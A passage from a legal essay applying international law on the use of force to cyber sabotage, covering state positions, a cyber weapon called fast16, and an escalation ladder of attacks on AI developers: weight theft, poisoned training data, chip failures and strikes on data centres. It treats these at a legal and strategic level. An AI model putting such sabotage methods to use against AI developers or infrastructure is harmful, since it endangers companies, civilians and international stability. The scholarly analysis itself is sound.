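France has gone furthest. In a 2019 statement that CCDCOE reproduces, it said it "does not rule out" treating an operation without physical effects as a use of force. It would consider whether the attacker and the target were military, how far the attacker had got into the system, and what effects the operation achieved or intended. Its examples include breaking into military systems to weaken French defences, and financing or training people to carry out cyberattacks on France. The financing example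 is hard to reconcile with the *Nicaragua* ruling on funding guerrillas.

The Netherlands said in the same year that it could not rule out that an operation with a "very serious financial or economic impact" would count as force. This went further than two government advisory bodies, which had written in 2011 that the Charter prohibits armed force with a real or potential physical impact. Both France and the Netherlands said only that such an operation might be force.

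Italy says it is "controversial" whether mere loss of functionality counts as a use of force, but sees an argument for counting it, since societies that rely on computers can lose essential services without physical damage. Australia's list of relevant harms includes damage to a state's "functioning", which could cover a long outage. Brazil places digital attacks with no direct physical effects among the "grey areas" on which states may struggle to agree.

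The United States ties force more closely to physical harm. Its Defense Department said in 2020 that its lawyers ask whether an operation causes injury or damage that would be considered force if it came from "a missile or a mine". It added that the targeted state might judge the operation differently. Britain similarly looks for effects like those of a physical attack. Neither country expressly rules out that an operation without physical effects could be force, but their statements offer little support for that claim.

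Israel's deputy attorney general for international law, Roy Schöndorf, took a similar position in December 2020. He tied the use of force to expected physical damage, injury or death, but allowed that states might later need to consider whether operations that cause none of these also qualify. In their 2020 statement, Iran's armed forces reserved the term for operations that cause, or would probably cause, widespread and serious material damage to people or property. They described operations with intangible effects that threaten national security as violations of sovereignty.

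China has said less about the threshold. In a 2021 paper on rules for cyberspace, it urged prudence in applying the law on force there, to avoid turning cyberspace into a battlefield, and did not say what effects would qualify as a use of force. In its common position, adopted in 2024, the African Union applies the threshold by comparing the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of conventional violence. The Union is much stricter on sovereignty. In its view, a state breaks the law by entering computer systems on another state's territory without authorisation, even if it does no harm.

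By these tests, neither the states suspected of making fast16 nor the state that was its probable target would clearly call it force. France might, because fast16 was intended to weaken a bomb programme, which is a military target. All these statements were made at least fourteen years after fast16, so they are better evidence of how governments would judge the next such operation than of the law in 2005.

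### The sabotage ladder and the law

The next such operation could target an AI developer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an "escalation ladder" of actions a state might take against a rival's AI project. Spying is at the bottom. The next actions, above a "covert sabotage threshold", are stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), secretly interfering with training runs, and using cyberattacks to make chips fail more often. Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants and the deletion of code are above an "overt sabotage threshold". Physical strikes on the same targets are next, and attacks on many data centres at once and threats against things unrelated to AI are at the top.

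The ladder reflects a strategist's perspective and orders its steps mainly by how openly a state acts. Governments and legal experts developed the relevant rules with other targets in mind, so any legal classification of these acts is an inference.

| Act | Likely classification | Best contrary argument | Victim's lawful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying on a developer | Not force, and not unlawful as such | Any unauthorised entry violates sovereignty, as the African Union holds | Expelling diplomats, sanctions, prosecution; countermeasures if the entry was unlawful |
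| Stealing model weights | Not force; a form of spying, since the owner keeps its copy | France counts break-ins that compromise its defences, and some models have military uses | The same as for spying |
| Degrading a training run | Probably not force; probably a violation of sovereignty, if that is a binding rule | The French criteria, or the Dutch one if the economic loss is very serious | Countermeasures short of force |
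| Making chips fail | Force if more than a trivial number burn out; probably not if a restart revives them | Chips often fail anyway, and the damage is slight beside that of a bomb | Countermeasures; self-defence only if the damage is grave enough for an armed attack |
| Disabling cooling or power | Force if it damages equipment or foreseeably hurts people; doubtful if it only causes a shutdown | A severe outage can be as grave as destruction, as some Tallinn experts thought | Countermeasures; self-defence if the effects are grave and more attacks are likely |
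| Bombing a data centre | Force, and very probably an armed attack | The attacker was defending itself against AI that would soon leave it helpless | Necessary and proportionate force, reported to the Security Council, with help from allies on request |

Under the American rule, the victim could claim self-defence against any of the acts that count as force.

Acts higher on the ladder are not always more serious in law. Secretly burning out several thousand chips ranks below overt sabotage, but it destroys a good deal of expensive property and is probably a use of force. Openly deleting a developer's code ranks higher, yet it may not be a use of force at all, especially if the developer has backups. A government that relied on the ladder could therefore believe it was acting with restraint while its rival prepared a legal case for self-defence.

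The ladder also groups theft with sabotage, which is odd. Copying a model leaves the original working, so in law it is espionage, however much the copy is worth. Deleting the original afterwards would go beyond espionage.

Degrading a training run is the case most like fast16. Hendrycks and colleagues mention poisoned data and corrupted weights, and point out that training is unpredictable enough to hide many attacks. The French criteria fit such sabotage best when an army trains or funds the model. The Dutch criterion fits less well than it first seems to, because the Dutch government was presumably thinking of harm to a country. If a saboteur wasted 40 per cent of a billion-dollar run, the $400 million loss would hurt the company badly but would hardly register in the American economy.

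A victim might be better off if such sabotage did not count as force. The victim could then spoil one of the attacker's training runs as a countermeasure, provided that the original sabotage was unlawful. If the sabotage were force but short of an armed attack, most lawyers would consider the same response unlawful. The right to take countermeasures has limited practical value, since the victim may not discover the sabotage until there is nothing left to stop.

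A state that bombed a data centre and claimed self-defence would face the same objections as a state making that claim for Stuxnet. The objections might even be stronger, because a state training a powerful model may not have decided to attack anyone or acquired the means to do so. Supporters of the bombing could answer that it will be too late to resist once a hostile state has superintelligence. Few governments accepted Israel's similar argument about Iran's centrifuges in 2025, and there is less agreement about what the danger from AI is or when it would arrive.

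### The threat itself

Article 2(4) forbids the threat of force as well as its use. This is a particular problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because the theory works only if states know that their rivals are prepared to sabotage them. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for that readiness to be "common knowledge", partly to gain leverage for inspections.

Japan told the UN in 2021 that a threat of force generally means showing an intention to use force unless the other state accepts one's arguments or demands. A government that said it would bomb a rival's data centres unless the rival let inspectors in would fit this definition almost exactly. If bombing the data centres would be unlawful, so would the threat, even if it were never carried out. Nuclear deterrence differs because nuclear states normally threaten to respond to an attack, which they can present as self-defence, whereas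 this theory has them threaten a state for building something.

A threat to spoil training runs would escape this objection if spoiling a run is not force, but the rule against intervention would still be an obstacle. It is hard to call secret sabotage like Stuxnet coercive, but the term fits a public threat because the rival knows exactly what the other state wants it to stop doing. Whether to develop AI is presumably a matter that each country may decide for itself unless it has agreed otherwise. CCDCOE cites the Tallinn experts' view that a coercive operation breaks the rule even if it fails to change the victim's policy.

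### Private companies and civilian users

The Iranian state owned the centrifuges at Natanz, whereas companies own most of the chips that train advanced AI. A missile that destroys a privately owned factory is still force against the country where the factory stands, and under the Tallinn test, damage counts regardless of who owns the property. Ownership matters more when an attack causes no damage. The French criteria include whether the target is military, and one way of violating sovereignty is to interfere with inherently governmental functions, which a company's training run usually is not.

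A data centre's location can matter more than its owner's nationality in deciding which country may act in self-defence. When Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in March 2026, they struck the territory of the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, so those two countries had the clearest right of self-defence. The United States was already at war with Iran and did not need to claim that right. In peacetime it would have had to argue that an attack on an American company's property abroad was an attack on the United States, or wait for the host government to ask for help. If a developer rents computing power in several countries, an attack on its operations could give several governments a claim but none of them a strong reason to pursue it.

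The company has few options. Only states may take countermeasures, and a developer that hacked back would be committing a crime in most countries. The company can repair the damage, call the police and ask its government to act. It may also prefer to say nothing, since customers and investors would be worried to learn that a foreign agency had been altering its models. The attack would then leave little on the public record, as happened after Stuxnet because Iran said little.

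Article 2(4) does not apply to a private saboteur with no state behind them, but it may apply if the saboteur is an employee bribed to act for a foreign intelligence service. A country has a stronger complaint about sovereignty against agents who work inside it without its consent than against hackers who operate from abroad.

Civilian users matter to the legal analysis mainly because of the harm they might suffer. If a data centre also runs a hospital's records, and an attacker can foresee that patients will die when it shuts down, the operation would be a use of force on almost any view, even if it damaged no machines. Estonia's example of force is an operation against critical infrastructure that causes serious damage, injury or death. Classifying the data centre as "critical infrastructure" makes little legal difference by itself. A UN group of government experts agreed in 2015 that states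 should not intentionally damage such infrastructure in breach of their legal obligations, but CCDCOE concludes that this was a voluntary norm and that no separate legal rule has emerged. Attacks on infrastructure have become common, and governments have mostly not condemned them in legal terms.

During a war, the parties may direct attacks only at military objectives and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. A data centre that trains targeting software for an army could qualify as an objective even if a hospital shares it, but the attacker would have to weigh the harm to patients against the military gain from disabling the software. These limits apply to "attacks", and it is disputed whether loss of functionality alone makes an operation an attack. Schöndorf said that an operation must be expected to cause physical damage to count as one. France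 said in 2019 that it is enough if the target can no longer provide its service, even temporarily. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that data is not an "object" in the legal sense. On the narrowest of these views, an army could corrupt or erase a civilian company's model without breaking the rule against attacking civilian objects, although it would still have a general duty to take care to spare civilians.
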